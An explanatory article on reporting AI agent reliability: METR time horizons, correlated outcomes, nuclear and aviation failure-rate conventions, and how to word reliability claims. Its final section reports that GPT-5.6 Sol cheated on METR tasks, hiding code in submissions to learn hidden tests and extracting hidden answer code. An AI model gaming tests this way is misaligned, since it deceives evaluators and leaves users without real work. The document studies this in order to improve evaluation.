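# Reporting the reliability of AI agents at high percentiles

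## What a reliability figure for an AI agent says

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files or searching the web. It works through a job in many steps without a person directing each one. Evaluators measure an agent's reliability by giving it tasks and scoring each result as a success or failure. They usually report an average, such as the share of tasks the agent completed, or the length of task that it completes half the time. People who decide whether to hand work to an agent often need to know about rarer failures. A company that lets an agent change its payroll records, for example, wants to know whether the agent fails once in twenty jobs or once in a thousand, and how good the evidence for that is.

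Passing 95 of 100 tests is not enough to call an agent 95% reliable, because the score alone doesn't show which tasks the tests contained, whether the agent would pass the same ones again, or how far its true success rate may be from 95%.

The choice of tasks can change the figure substantially. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report on how the company uses agents in its own research, puts their success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. With the same agent, a team that assigns four monitoring jobs for every job writing serving code would see an average success rate of about 68%, while a team with the opposite mix would see about 36%.

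An agent that passes 95 of 100 different tasks, with one attempt at each, may or may not fail the same five on a rerun. It may be unable to do those five and always succeed at the rest. A second round would then produce the same failures, and a user who learned to recognise such tasks could avoid giving them to the agent. Or it may be able to do all 100 but fail at any of them one time in twenty. The failures would then vary from round to round, and no selection of tasks would avoid them. Real agents show a mixture of the two patterns. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the Berkeley research non-profit METR publishes its measurements, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

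Luck also affects the score. If test outcomes are independent, an agent with a true success rate of 90% will pass 95 or more of 100 tests about 6% of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 98% will pass 95 or fewer about 5% of the time. A score of 95 is therefore not strong evidence against either rate, although the 90% agent fails five times as often as the 98% agent.

### Three meanings of a percentile

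A percentage in a reliability report can refer to the agent, the testing method or a rank order, and readers easily confuse the three.

The reliability level is the success probability claimed for an agent. A reliability level of 99% means an average of 10 failures in 1,000 runs.

Tests support a bound on an agent's failure rate, such as "the agent fails on fewer than 1% of runs". If evaluators state that bound with 95% confidence, their method gives a correct bound at least 95% of the time. The 95% describes the method, not the agent's success rate or, strictly, the probability that this particular bound is true. To calculate that probability, evaluators would also have to assume how likely each failure rate was before the tests began.

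In the ordinary statistical sense, a percentile is a position in a ranking. In a suite of 200 tasks, the worst 5% are the ten on which the agent succeeds least often. If the agent succeeds in 80% of runs on those ten and always succeeds on the other 190, its average is 99%, but a user whose work resembles the ten sees twenty times the average failure rate. Months can also be ranked, by their number of failures. A firm that gives a 99% agent 1,000 unrelated tasks a month should expect 10 failures in an average month and 16 or more in about one month out of twenty, even if the agent never changes. The upper end of a distribution can also be far from the middle. OpenAI found that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

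A single claim can contain all three, as in "With 95% confidence, the agent succeeds in at least 99% of runs on at least 90% of tasks of this kind." The reliability level is 99%, the confidence level is 95%, and 90% is the share of tasks the claim covers, counting from the easiest. The claim sets no minimum success rate for the hardest tenth of tasks.

### Tasks, runs and time horizons

A task is one defined piece of work with a rule for scoring success or failure. METR also requires that it not be trivially divisible into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a 1,000-hour task. Some tasks are scored on a scale and need a cut-off for success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's method, set the cut-off at a level that represents human performance.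 A stricter cut-off turns some successes into failures and so lowers the reliability figure.

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task. METR places the agent in the task's environment and limits how long it can work and how much text it can process. Human reviewers then examine runs in which the agent may have passed by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the work, and correct the score where necessary.

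Human time is how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks while timed, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For three successes of 30, 60 and 120 minutes, that is the cube root of their product, 60 minutes; the ordinary average would be 70. These professionals have no background knowledge of the project, which can make them much slower. When Kwa and colleagues tried real issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Human time measures a task's difficulty rather than the agent's working time, which is typically several times shorter for successful runs.

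An agent's success curve plots its success probability against human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the curve's value at a given human time as the agent's average success rate over tasks of that length from a specified population. They assume that the curve falls steadily as tasks get longer, so each probability *p* that it reaches corresponds to exactly one human time, called the time horizon at *p*.

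A hypothetical agent might succeed on about 98% of one-minute tasks, 80% of 24-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is two hours, its 80% horizon is 24 minutes, and its 98% horizon is little more than a minute. The ratio between the first two is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. An analyst who assumes a formula relating success rate to task length can calculate a horizon at any level, but the result at 98% or 99% depends heavily on whether the formula holds for very short tasks. Kwa and colleagues wrote that their data did not allow confident measurement even at 95%. METR does not publish 99% horizons. It says they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be very sensitive to any broken task in the suite.

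A horizon is also an average over tasks, so it is ambiguous in the same way as the 95-out-of-100 score. A two-hour 50% horizon could mean that the agent can do half of all two-hour tasks, or that it has an even chance on each. GPT-5's results fall between the two, since it always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third.

### METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite

METR released Time Horizon 1.1, the current version of its task suite, in January 2026. It contains 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the number of tasks from each source, and the paper by Kwa and colleagues gives the range of times humans take on the tasks from each source.

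| Part of the suite | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software atomic actions | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps, such as picking the shell script out of four files |
| HCAST | 157 | About 1 minute to 30 hours | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 5 | 8 hours | Research engineering in machine learning |

Few of the tasks are long. METR counts 31 that take eight hours or more, and according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), three quarters of the tasks on which people have been timed take less than 1.3 hours.

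In its original study, METR ran each agent about eight times on each task in an older suite of 170 tasks. METR now says it does six runs per task, or 1,368 runs per agent for 228 tasks. METR has published the outcomes of individual runs, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, counts 24,008 of them for Time Horizon 1.1 across all agents.

Many of the human times are estimates. People typically made about four attempts at a task, but Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the tasks these attempts gave no usable time, so an expert's estimate was used instead. METR has measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Together, these figures imply that about 84% of the long tasks rely on estimates, compared with roughly 20% of the others. The usual calculation still treats every human time as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an analysis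 on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

Tasks can be faulty too. When METR updated its older suite to Time Horizon 1.1, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks and revised the definitions of another 40, almost a third of the suite in total. The reason was generally that a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or agents could easily pass without doing the work. A few faulty tasks make little difference at success rates near 50%, but they can determine whether an agent reaches 99%. If the scorer rejects correct work on 2 tasks out of 100, a flawless agent scores 98%.

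The results above cover tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has begun to test other kinds. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents newer measurements that METR published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A high success rate on Time Horizon 1.1 is weak evidence that a model can do this kind of work.

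### Independent outcomes and shared causes

Two outcomes are independent if knowing one does not change the probability of the other. A fair coin that has just landed heads still has a one-half chance of landing heads again, so the chance of two heads in a row is one half times one half, or one quarter.

Suppose an agent fails on 5% of its runs. If its failures are independent, two given runs both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. If the agent instead fails only when a certain server is down, which happens on one day in twenty, two runs on the same day both fail with probability one in twenty. The agent's long-run success rate is 95% in both cases, but in the second, an evaluator who ran all 100 tests on a single day would see either 100 passes or none, and would learn no more than from one run. Zhao considers something close to this the most plausible way for independence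 to fail in agent tests, because evaluators launch runs in batches and the runs in a batch share infrastructure.

The task itself is another shared cause. Suppose that in the GPT-5 pattern the agent has an even chance on each task in the mixed third, so that its average success rate is one half. If two runs of the same task were independent, both would succeed a quarter of the time. But both succeed on every task in the solved third and a quarter of the time in the mixed third, so the probability is 5/12, or about 42%. (Evaluators write this probability as pass^2, and pass^k for *k* runs.) A first success makes it likely that the task is one of the easy ones, which raises the chance of a second from one half to five sixths. Whether the outcomes are independent depends on what one already knows, because the first result might add no information about the second for someone who already knew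 the agent's success probability on that particular task.

Outcomes can also be related across tasks in the same family. An agent that misunderstands a simulation package, for example, will probably fail every task in the family that uses it. Nguyen and Fithian call it "certainly wrong" to treat all outcomes in METR's data as independent given how long each task takes a human, though they add that this doesn't necessarily make the success curves wrong. Related outcomes don't necessarily shift an average, but they contain less information than the same number of unrelated ones, so 1,368 runs on 228 tasks from 79 families can leave an agent's success rate much less certain than the number of runs suggests.

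## How safety-critical industries state failure rates

Writers on AI agents often cite safety-critical engineering as a better model for reporting reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, write that aviation, nuclear power and the car industry quantify the risk of rare, severe failures instead of hiding it behind average success rates. Engineers in these industries mostly use percentiles for physical quantities that have to stay on the safe side of a limit, such as a temperature or the strength of a metal. For how often a system fails, they mostly use a mean, as AI evaluators do, but they calculate it separately for each narrowly defined kind of failure.

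| Field | What engineers state | Figure they use |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling after a pipe break | Peak temperature of the fuel's metal casing | 95th percentile, with 95% confidence |
| Earthquake resistance of nuclear plants | Ground shaking at which a component has a 5% chance of failing | 95% confidence bound |
| Aircraft materials | Strength that 99% or 90% of the material exceeds | 95% confidence bound |
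| Aircraft systems | Failures per flight hour | Mean |
| Industrial safety systems | Probability of failing when needed | Mean |
| US nuclear risk assessment | Core damage accidents per reactor-year | Mean, alongside the 5th and 95th percentiles |

### The 95/95 criterion for nuclear reactors

If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, coolant escapes and the fuel heats up. The emergency cooling system has to keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Engineers simulate the accident on a computer because they can't test this by breaking pipes in working reactors. They don't know the inputs exactly, such as how well the fuel conducts heat, so the peak temperature is also uncertain.

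The US rules of 1974 required pessimistic assumptions in simulations of emergency core cooling. In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to allow realistic simulations too, provided that the operator quantified the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), the NRC's guide to these simulations, accepted a probability of 95%, mainly because engineers already used that level in similar work. The NRC did not require a confidence level. An operator who could justify a normal distribution could use the mean plus two standard deviations. The 95th percentile is only 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and the difference served as an allowance for errors in the assumed distribution.

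The second 95, for confidence, came later. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, traces it to the German company GRS, which took a method that the statistician Samuel Wilks had published in 1941 for factory quality control and applied it to accident simulations. As other companies adopted the method, regulators began to demand an explicit confidence level. Under the resulting 95/95 criterion, an operator must show with at least 95% confidence that the calculated temperature has at least a 95% probability of staying below the limit. The probability describes the spread of temperatures that the uncertain inputs produce. The confidence level accounts for the limited number of simulations the operator has run.

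To apply Wilks's method, an engineer draws a random value for each uncertain input, runs the simulation and notes the peak temperature, then repeats this with fresh values. The highest temperature from all runs serves as an upper bound on the 95th percentile. This bound is too low only if every run falls below the true 95th percentile. One run falls below it with probability 0.95, and *n* independent runs all do with probability 0.95ⁿ. That is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59, so 59 is the smallest number of runs that gives 95% confidence. If the highest of the 59 temperatures is 2,050°F, the operator has met the 95/95 criterion for a limit of 2,200°F.

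Statisticians call such a bound a tolerance limit. Wilks's version works for any continuous temperature distribution, so the engineer doesn't need to justify assuming a normal distribution. The engineer can also do more runs and use the second-highest of 93 or the third-highest of 124 as the 95/95 limit.

The highest of 59 runs is usually an overestimate of the 95th percentile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested this method on a distribution whose true 95th percentile was 1.645 and got 2.313, about 41% too high. On average, the highest of 59 runs lies above 98.3% of the distribution. An operator may dislike this because it makes a reactor look closer to its limit than it is. Mendizábal Sanz notes that a regulator may welcome the excess because it adds to the safety margin.

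Mendizábal Sanz also compares the 95/95 criterion with a mean. A regulator could merge the two kinds of uncertainty and require only that the probability of staying below the limit, averaged over all the random samples an engineer might draw, be at least 95%. Then 19 runs would be enough, because a new run has a 19 in 20 chance of coming out below the highest of 19 earlier ones. But the highest of 19 runs would fall short of the true 95th percentile 38% of the time (0.95¹⁹ = 0.38). Regulators who keep the two figures separate accept that error only 5% of the time, so the operator has to do 40 more runs.

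The 5% in this criterion applies only after a pipe has broken, which should be very rare, and the NRC allows operators to limit the calculation to the worst size and position of break. It is therefore not the failure rate of a reactor. The agency also wrote that in accidents with small breaks, the uncertainty of the calculation matters much less than whether operators recognise what is happening and have working equipment.

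The criterion also becomes weaker if an operator applies it separately to several limits. Reactors have limits on temperature, oxidation of the tubes and the amount of hydrogen produced. If a reactor has a 95% chance of meeting each of three independent limits, it has only an 86% chance of meeting all of them. Mendizábal Sanz therefore considers it safer for regulators to set the 95/95 level for all the limits jointly.

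### Percentiles for earthquakes and aircraft materials

Nuclear engineers use a similar pair of figures for earthquakes. A component's "high confidence of low probability of failure" value, or HCLPF, is the level of ground shaking at which they have 95% confidence that its probability of failure is no more than 5%. They usually assume that the component's capacity follows a lognormal distribution, and they separate random variation between earthquakes and components from uncertainty about the median capacity.

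Suppose a pump has an estimated median capacity of 1 g (the acceleration due to gravity), meaning that shaking of that strength would make it fail half the time. If the two standard deviations of the logarithm are 0.25 and 0.35, its HCLPF is *e* raised to the power −1.645 × (0.25 + 0.35), or 0.37 g. The engineers therefore rely on the pump only up to that level of shaking.

Aircraft designers also state the strength of materials as a percentile with a confidence level. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of the material is stronger than its A-basis value, and at least 90% is stronger than its B-basis value. US rules require the 99% level where the failure of a single part would result in the loss of the structure's integrity, and allow the 90% level where other parts would take over the load. The percentile therefore depends on the consequences of failure, while the confidence level stays the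 same. With Wilks's method, the strength of the weakest of 29 test specimens would give a B-basis value, and that of the weakest of 299 would give an A-basis value.

An average would be of little use for either purpose, because about half of the parts would be weaker than average. Neither figure is a failure rate. An engineer also needs to know how often earthquakes of each strength occur to calculate how often a pump will fail in them, and the distribution of loads on a wing to calculate how often it will break.

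### Mean failure rates for aircraft systems

For the systems on board, such as flight controls and electrical power, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a mean. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on meeting the safety rule for large aircraft, defines the average probability per flight hour of a failure condition, which is a specified harmful state of the aircraft. It is the number of times the condition will occur, on the manufacturer's prediction, over the whole life of every aircraft of that type, divided by the total hours that those aircraft will fly. The FAA then sets a lower limit for more severe conditions:

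| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability allowed per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

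If a manufacturer builds 500 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 30 million hours. At these limits, the fleet would experience a given major condition about 300 times and a given hazardous condition about three times, and would have about a 3% chance of ever experiencing a given catastrophic condition. These figures are means, but a mean can measure the risk in the tail of a distribution when the event it counts is rare and severe.

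Rabanser and colleagues describe the aviation target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That limit applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all systems combined. If an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

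When manufacturers calculate the average, the FAA does not allow them to spread the risk of one phase over the whole flight. Suppose that a fault can cause a catastrophe only during landing and does so on 4 flights in a billion. If the aircraft's average flight lasts eight hours, dividing by flight time would give 0.5 per billion hours, which is within the limit. The FAA instead requires the manufacturer to divide the probability per flight by one hour, which gives 4 per billion hours. That is too high, even though the FAA will consider a figure up to three times the catastrophic limit close enough.

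This tolerance reflects how uncertain the calculations are. The FAA says that data on component failures are not usually precise enough for accurate estimates. It asks manufacturers to treat the uncertainty conservatively but doesn't specify a confidence level. Instead, it relies on requirements that don't depend on the calculated rate. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is, and two failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. Meeting every numerical limit provides only part of the evidence the FAA wants.

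### Mean failure rates for industrial plants and reactors

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, covers equipment such as a control that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. For equipment needed no more than once a year, the standard sets four levels of limits on the average probability of failure on demand, which is the probability that the equipment doesn't work when needed. The least strict level allows between 1 failure in 10 demands and 1 in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so the strictest allows between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Rabanser and colleagues give the strictest requirement as below 1 in 100,000, which is the far end of that range. For equipment needed more often, the standard limits failures per hour.

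The average here is over time. Suppose a valve develops hidden faults at a rate of one per million hours and a technician checks it once a year. The probability that it has a fault is close to zero just after a check and rises to nearly 0.9% by the end of the year's 8,760 hours, so the average is about 0.44%. The average is the right figure if an emergency is equally likely at any time of the year, but a plant whose emergencies tend to come just before the annual check would face about twice the risk.

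The standard's 2010 edition also requires at least 70% confidence in the failure rates that go into the calculation, and one route to compliance requires more than 90% confidence that the system meets its target. If a set of valves has run for a million hours without a failure, the observed rate is zero, but the 70% upper bound is 1.2 failures per million hours and the 95% upper bound is 3. An engineer who uses the 70% bound in the formula gets a result that looks like a plain average but already allows for some uncertainty in the data.

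Risk analysts at US nuclear plants also use means. They list the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each would occur, and add up the results. Because they don't know the failure rates exactly, they get a range of possible core damage frequencies. The NRC compares the mean of this range with its benchmarks, including one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. The analysts also report the 5th and 95th percentiles to show how wide the range is. The NRC thus uses a mean for core damage frequency, although it uses a 95th percentile for fuel temperature.

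### How far apart the mean and the 95th percentile can be

Suppose that analysts describe their uncertainty about a reactor's core damage frequency with a lognormal distribution. They put the median at 3 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years and the 95th percentile at ten times that, or 30. The standard deviation σ of the logarithm follows from the ratio of the two, since the 95th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above the median:

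σ = ln(10) / 1.645 = 1.40

The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by *e*^(σ²/2). Here that factor is *e*^0.98, or about 2.7, so the mean is 8 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. The benchmark is 10 per 100,000 (one in 10,000), so the reactor meets it if the NRC uses the mean, but its rate is three times the benchmark if the NRC uses the 95th percentile.

In this example the 95th percentile is stricter than the mean, but the order reverses when the uncertainty is very wide. The 95th percentile is *e*^(1.645σ) times the median and the mean is *e*^(σ²/2) times the median, so the mean is higher when σ is above 3.29.

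| σ | 95th percentile ÷ median | Mean ÷ median | Percentile at which the mean lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 60th |
| 1.4 | 10 | 2.7 | 76th |
| 2 | 27 | 7.4 | 84th |
| 3.29 | 224 | 224 | 95th |
| 4 | 720 | 2,981 | 98th |

When σ is 4, most of the mean comes from a small chance of a very high failure rate, while the 95th percentile leaves out the worst 5% of cases. An analyst has to be careful when using such a wide lognormal distribution for a probability, because it can include values above 1. If the median failure probability is one in a million and σ is 4, the formula gives a mean of about 0.003, but most of that comes from these impossible values. Counting them as 1 reduces the mean to about 0.0011, which is still higher than the 95th percentile of 0.0007.

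The reversal doesn't depend on the lognormal formula. Suppose an evaluator is 97% sure that an agent fails on one run in 100,000 but sees a 3% chance that a serious flaw makes it fail on one run in ten. The 95th percentile of the failure rate is one in 100,000, which doesn't reflect the possible flaw, whereas the mean is about one in 330.

### The case for each figure

A mean is the right figure for a decision that depends on expected loss. Suppose a company has 10,000 similar jobs to delegate, and each failure costs it $50. It knows that Agent A fails on 0.4% of jobs. It has less evidence about Agent B, and estimates a 90% chance that B's failure rate is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 2%. The mean for Agent B is 0.29%, so the company should expect 29 failures and a loss of $1,450, compared with 40 failures and $2,000 for Agent A. If the company makes many such decisions and can absorb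 an occasional bad one, it will lose less in the long run by choosing the agent with the lower mean.

Agent A is the better choice by the 95th percentile, which is 0.4% for Agent A and 2% for Agent B. Those rates would mean 40 and 200 failures. A company that could cope with 40 failures but not with 200 has good reason to choose Agent A, even though it should expect more failures from Agent A. Delegating more jobs to Agent B wouldn't average out the risk, because every job has the same unknown failure rate.

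A mean and a confidence bound also require different evidence. To calculate the mean of an unknown failure rate, an analyst has to assign a probability to every possible rate, including very high ones. When there is little data, the mean depends mainly on these assumed probabilities. Wilks's method and other confidence bounds don't need them, so a regulator and an operator who disagree about how safe a design is can still agree on whether it has passed. A regulator who wants to guard against uncertainty about the rate therefore has a practical reason to ask for a bound.

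In nuclear risk assessment, US analysts report both a mean and an upper bound. AI evaluators could do the same, giving the mean for users who want to estimate expected losses and the upper bound for those who need to guard against unexpectedly bad outcomes. But the evaluators would need to state what distribution of failure rates they assumed when calculating the mean.

### What AI evaluators can take from these industries

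Engineers in these fields state what a failure rate is counted against, such as flight hours, demands on a safety system or years of reactor operation. An evaluator of agents can do the same by specifying the kind of task and counting failures per run. If an error is possible only in some jobs, the rate should be counted against those jobs. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong files on one job in 1,000 overall, but only one job in 50 involves deleting anything, then it fails on one in 20 of the jobs where the error is possible.

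*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report the mean time between failures, another standard engineering measure. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's website on AI policy, defines it as the average time a repairable system runs between failures. Readers can easily mistake this average for a period of safe operation. A system with a mean time between failures of 1,000 hours and a constant failure rate has only a 37% chance of running that long without a failure. It has a 95% chance of running for 51 hours without one, and a 99% chance of running for 10 hours.

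Evaluators can also state a confidence level and, as nuclear regulators do, put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system is reliable. Mendizábal Sanz writes that a reactor should be assumed not to meet the criterion until its operator shows that it does. On the same principle, an agent that had taken too few tests would not qualify for a 99% claim even if it had passed all of them.

The third practice to adopt is to report severity separately from frequency. Rabanser and colleagues separately measure how often an agent breaks a rule, such as a ban on exposing personal data, and how much harm it does when it breaks one. They weight each violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its severity. They also combine the two measures into a safety score, which is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. An agent that commits a severe violation on 1% of tasks scores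 0.99, as does an agent that commits a minor one on 4%. The FAA would not treat those as equivalent, since it allows a minor failure condition a million times as often as a catastrophic one.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would conceal rare catastrophes, and they treat any decline in the safety measures as a separate constraint. Most of their twelve measures are still averages over runs or tasks. As in aviation, defining a failure narrowly and giving it its own limit protects readers from a misleading average.

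### What does not carry over to agents

Aircraft engineers can use past failure rates because the parts stay much the same. The FAA bases its judgement on an aircraft that the manufacturer builds to an approved design and the airline operates and maintains by approved procedures. A manufacturer that wants credit for a similar system's record has to identify the differences and explain why the record still applies. But an AI agent can change when its developer updates the model, the instructions or the tools. Mishra and colleagues note that new versions of AI systems are meant to outperform old ones, whereas repair at best makes a machine as good as new. They also note that a model can quickly become less accurate when its input data change, even if nobody has altered the model.

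Manufacturers also test aircraft equipment against defined levels of vibration, heat, humidity and electrical interference, and the FAA says conditions in service should be no more severe than those the equipment has qualified for. The NRC similarly warns engineers against using a formula outside the range of the data behind it, and asks them to allow for the added uncertainty if they do. AI evaluators have no comparable scale for the difficulty of an agent's work. The time a person needs for a task reflects part of its difficulty, but two tasks that each take an hour can differ in how clear the instructions are, how reliable the tools are and how much damage a mistake would cause. Mishra and colleagues argue that an AI model's performance depends on its environment much more than ordinary software's does, and that some of the model's errors may be impossible to remove.

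The largest difference is in the evidence that engineers have besides tests. Nobody could confirm a rate of one failure in a billion flight hours by flying test aircraft, and the FAA says exhaustive testing can be impossible for complex systems because engineers can't determine all the states they might enter. Manufacturers instead combine measured failure rates for individual parts with an analysis of how the parts work together. They also add backup systems and isolate them from one another. For errors in the design itself, they use what the FAA calls development assurance, a planned process to check that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. This process has to be more rigorous when the possible harm is more serious.

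An AI developer can isolate an agent, limit its permissions and have other software check its work. But nobody can yet derive a language model's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts, and a second copy of the same model is a poor backup because it may make the same mistake. In this respect an agent is more like a human pilot than a mechanical part. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of flight crew errors. Instead, it asks manufacturers to show that pilots would notice a fault and could reasonably be expected to deal with it in time. Manufacturers show this through the judgement of specialists and, where necessary, tests in simulators or in flight.

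The FAA has a procedure for new kinds of equipment that have too little data. The manufacturer makes the original analysis more cautious, for example by assuming frequent checks, and can later use the service record to justify less frequent ones. A company could introduce an agent similarly, with people reviewing all of its work at first and a smaller share as the record of successes grows. Each time the developer changed the model, the company would have to reconsider how much of that record still applied.

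## Deciding what the reliability claim covers

A company that wants to rely on tests of an agent has to decide what the results should show before it runs any. Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet work for AI agents in general, because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a failure, what demands an agent will face or what conditions it will work under. But a company that gives an agent one kind of job can settle these points for itself and write them into a single sentence with blanks:

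> With *(confidence level)* confidence, *(agent version, tools and permissions)* succeeds in at least *(reliability level)* of runs on *(population of tasks)*, and at most *(rate)* of runs cause *(severity of harm)*. A run fails if *(failure rule)*.

For a payroll agent, the company might fill the blanks like this:

> This claim covers the March version of the payroll agent, with write access to staff records but not to payments, when it handles address and bank-detail changes that UK staff request through the web form. A run fails if any record is wrong at the end or the agent skipped the identity check. With 95% confidence, the agent succeeds in at least 99% of these runs and changes another employee's record in at most 0.1% of them.

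The sentence contains two bounds, 99% and 0.1%. If the evaluator calculates each with 95% confidence, at least one of them could be wrong up to 10% of the time. To have 95% confidence in both together, the evaluator can calculate each with 97.5% confidence.

The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for reliability claims. It asks evaluators to set the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, because otherwise they can adjust the claim to fit the results. Suppose an agent falls just short of its target and has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the evaluator tests it on three separate selections of tasks and reports only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

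### The tasks and the agent

The description of the tasks should be precise enough for another evaluator to draw a fresh sample, for example "a random sample of all requests submitted through the web form last quarter". Public test suites rarely match anyone's workload that closely. A January 2026 note for METR, written by one of the time horizon paper's main authors, reports that METR staff, like most benchmark developers, mostly build tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. The note also reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work. A success rate from one of these fields therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

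The claim should also list what it leaves out. Hsu and colleagues use the example of an agent that reviews a bank's money-laundering alerts. The claim for this agent covers two patterns, splitting deposits to stay below reporting limits and moving funds rapidly. It excludes terrorist financing, sanctions evasion and several others. Hsu and colleagues also want evaluators to test whether the agent recognises a request outside its scope and either stops or passes it to a person.

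Hsu and colleagues identify an agent by its model, the software around the model, its tools, its access rights, the environment it runs in and the date this configuration was in use. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where Rabanser and colleagues publish updated results, shows why this matters. Their agent had failed every task with an Excel file because their software lacked a component for opening such files. Those failures didn't measure how well the model could work with spreadsheets.

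A claim also needs an expiry date. In both of Hsu and colleagues' worked examples, the claim expires after one month, or earlier if the institution materially changes the model, tools or controls.

### What counts as a failure

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways:

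| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The model's behavior was the same in all three cases, yet the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR believed that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

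A moderate amount of cheating can have an effect this large because success rates change slowly with task length. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on 12-hour tasks, of which 50 succeed honestly, 30 involve cheating and 20 fail honestly. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 71% (50 of 70) if the evaluator excludes the runs with cheating, and 80% if they count as successes. If cheating counts as failure, 12 hours is the agent's 50% horizon. If it counts as success, 12 hours is the agent's 80% horizon, and its 50% horizon would be somewhere between 48 and 72 hours, because 50% horizons are typically four to six times longer than 80% horizons. Estimates of long horizons are also based on very few tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

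A reliability claim should count cheating as failure, because the user doesn't get the work. If an agent cheats mainly on tasks it can't do, excluding those runs removes mostly failures from its record, though excluding them would be reasonable if the agent cheated at random. In METR's test, excluding them also left several of the most informative long tasks without data. Counting cheating as success makes even less sense for a user, whose real tasks have no hidden answer to extract.

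The rule only works if evaluators detect the cheating. If an agent cheats on 2% of runs and succeeds honestly on the rest, its true success rate is 98%, but it will score 99% if evaluators miss half of the cheating.

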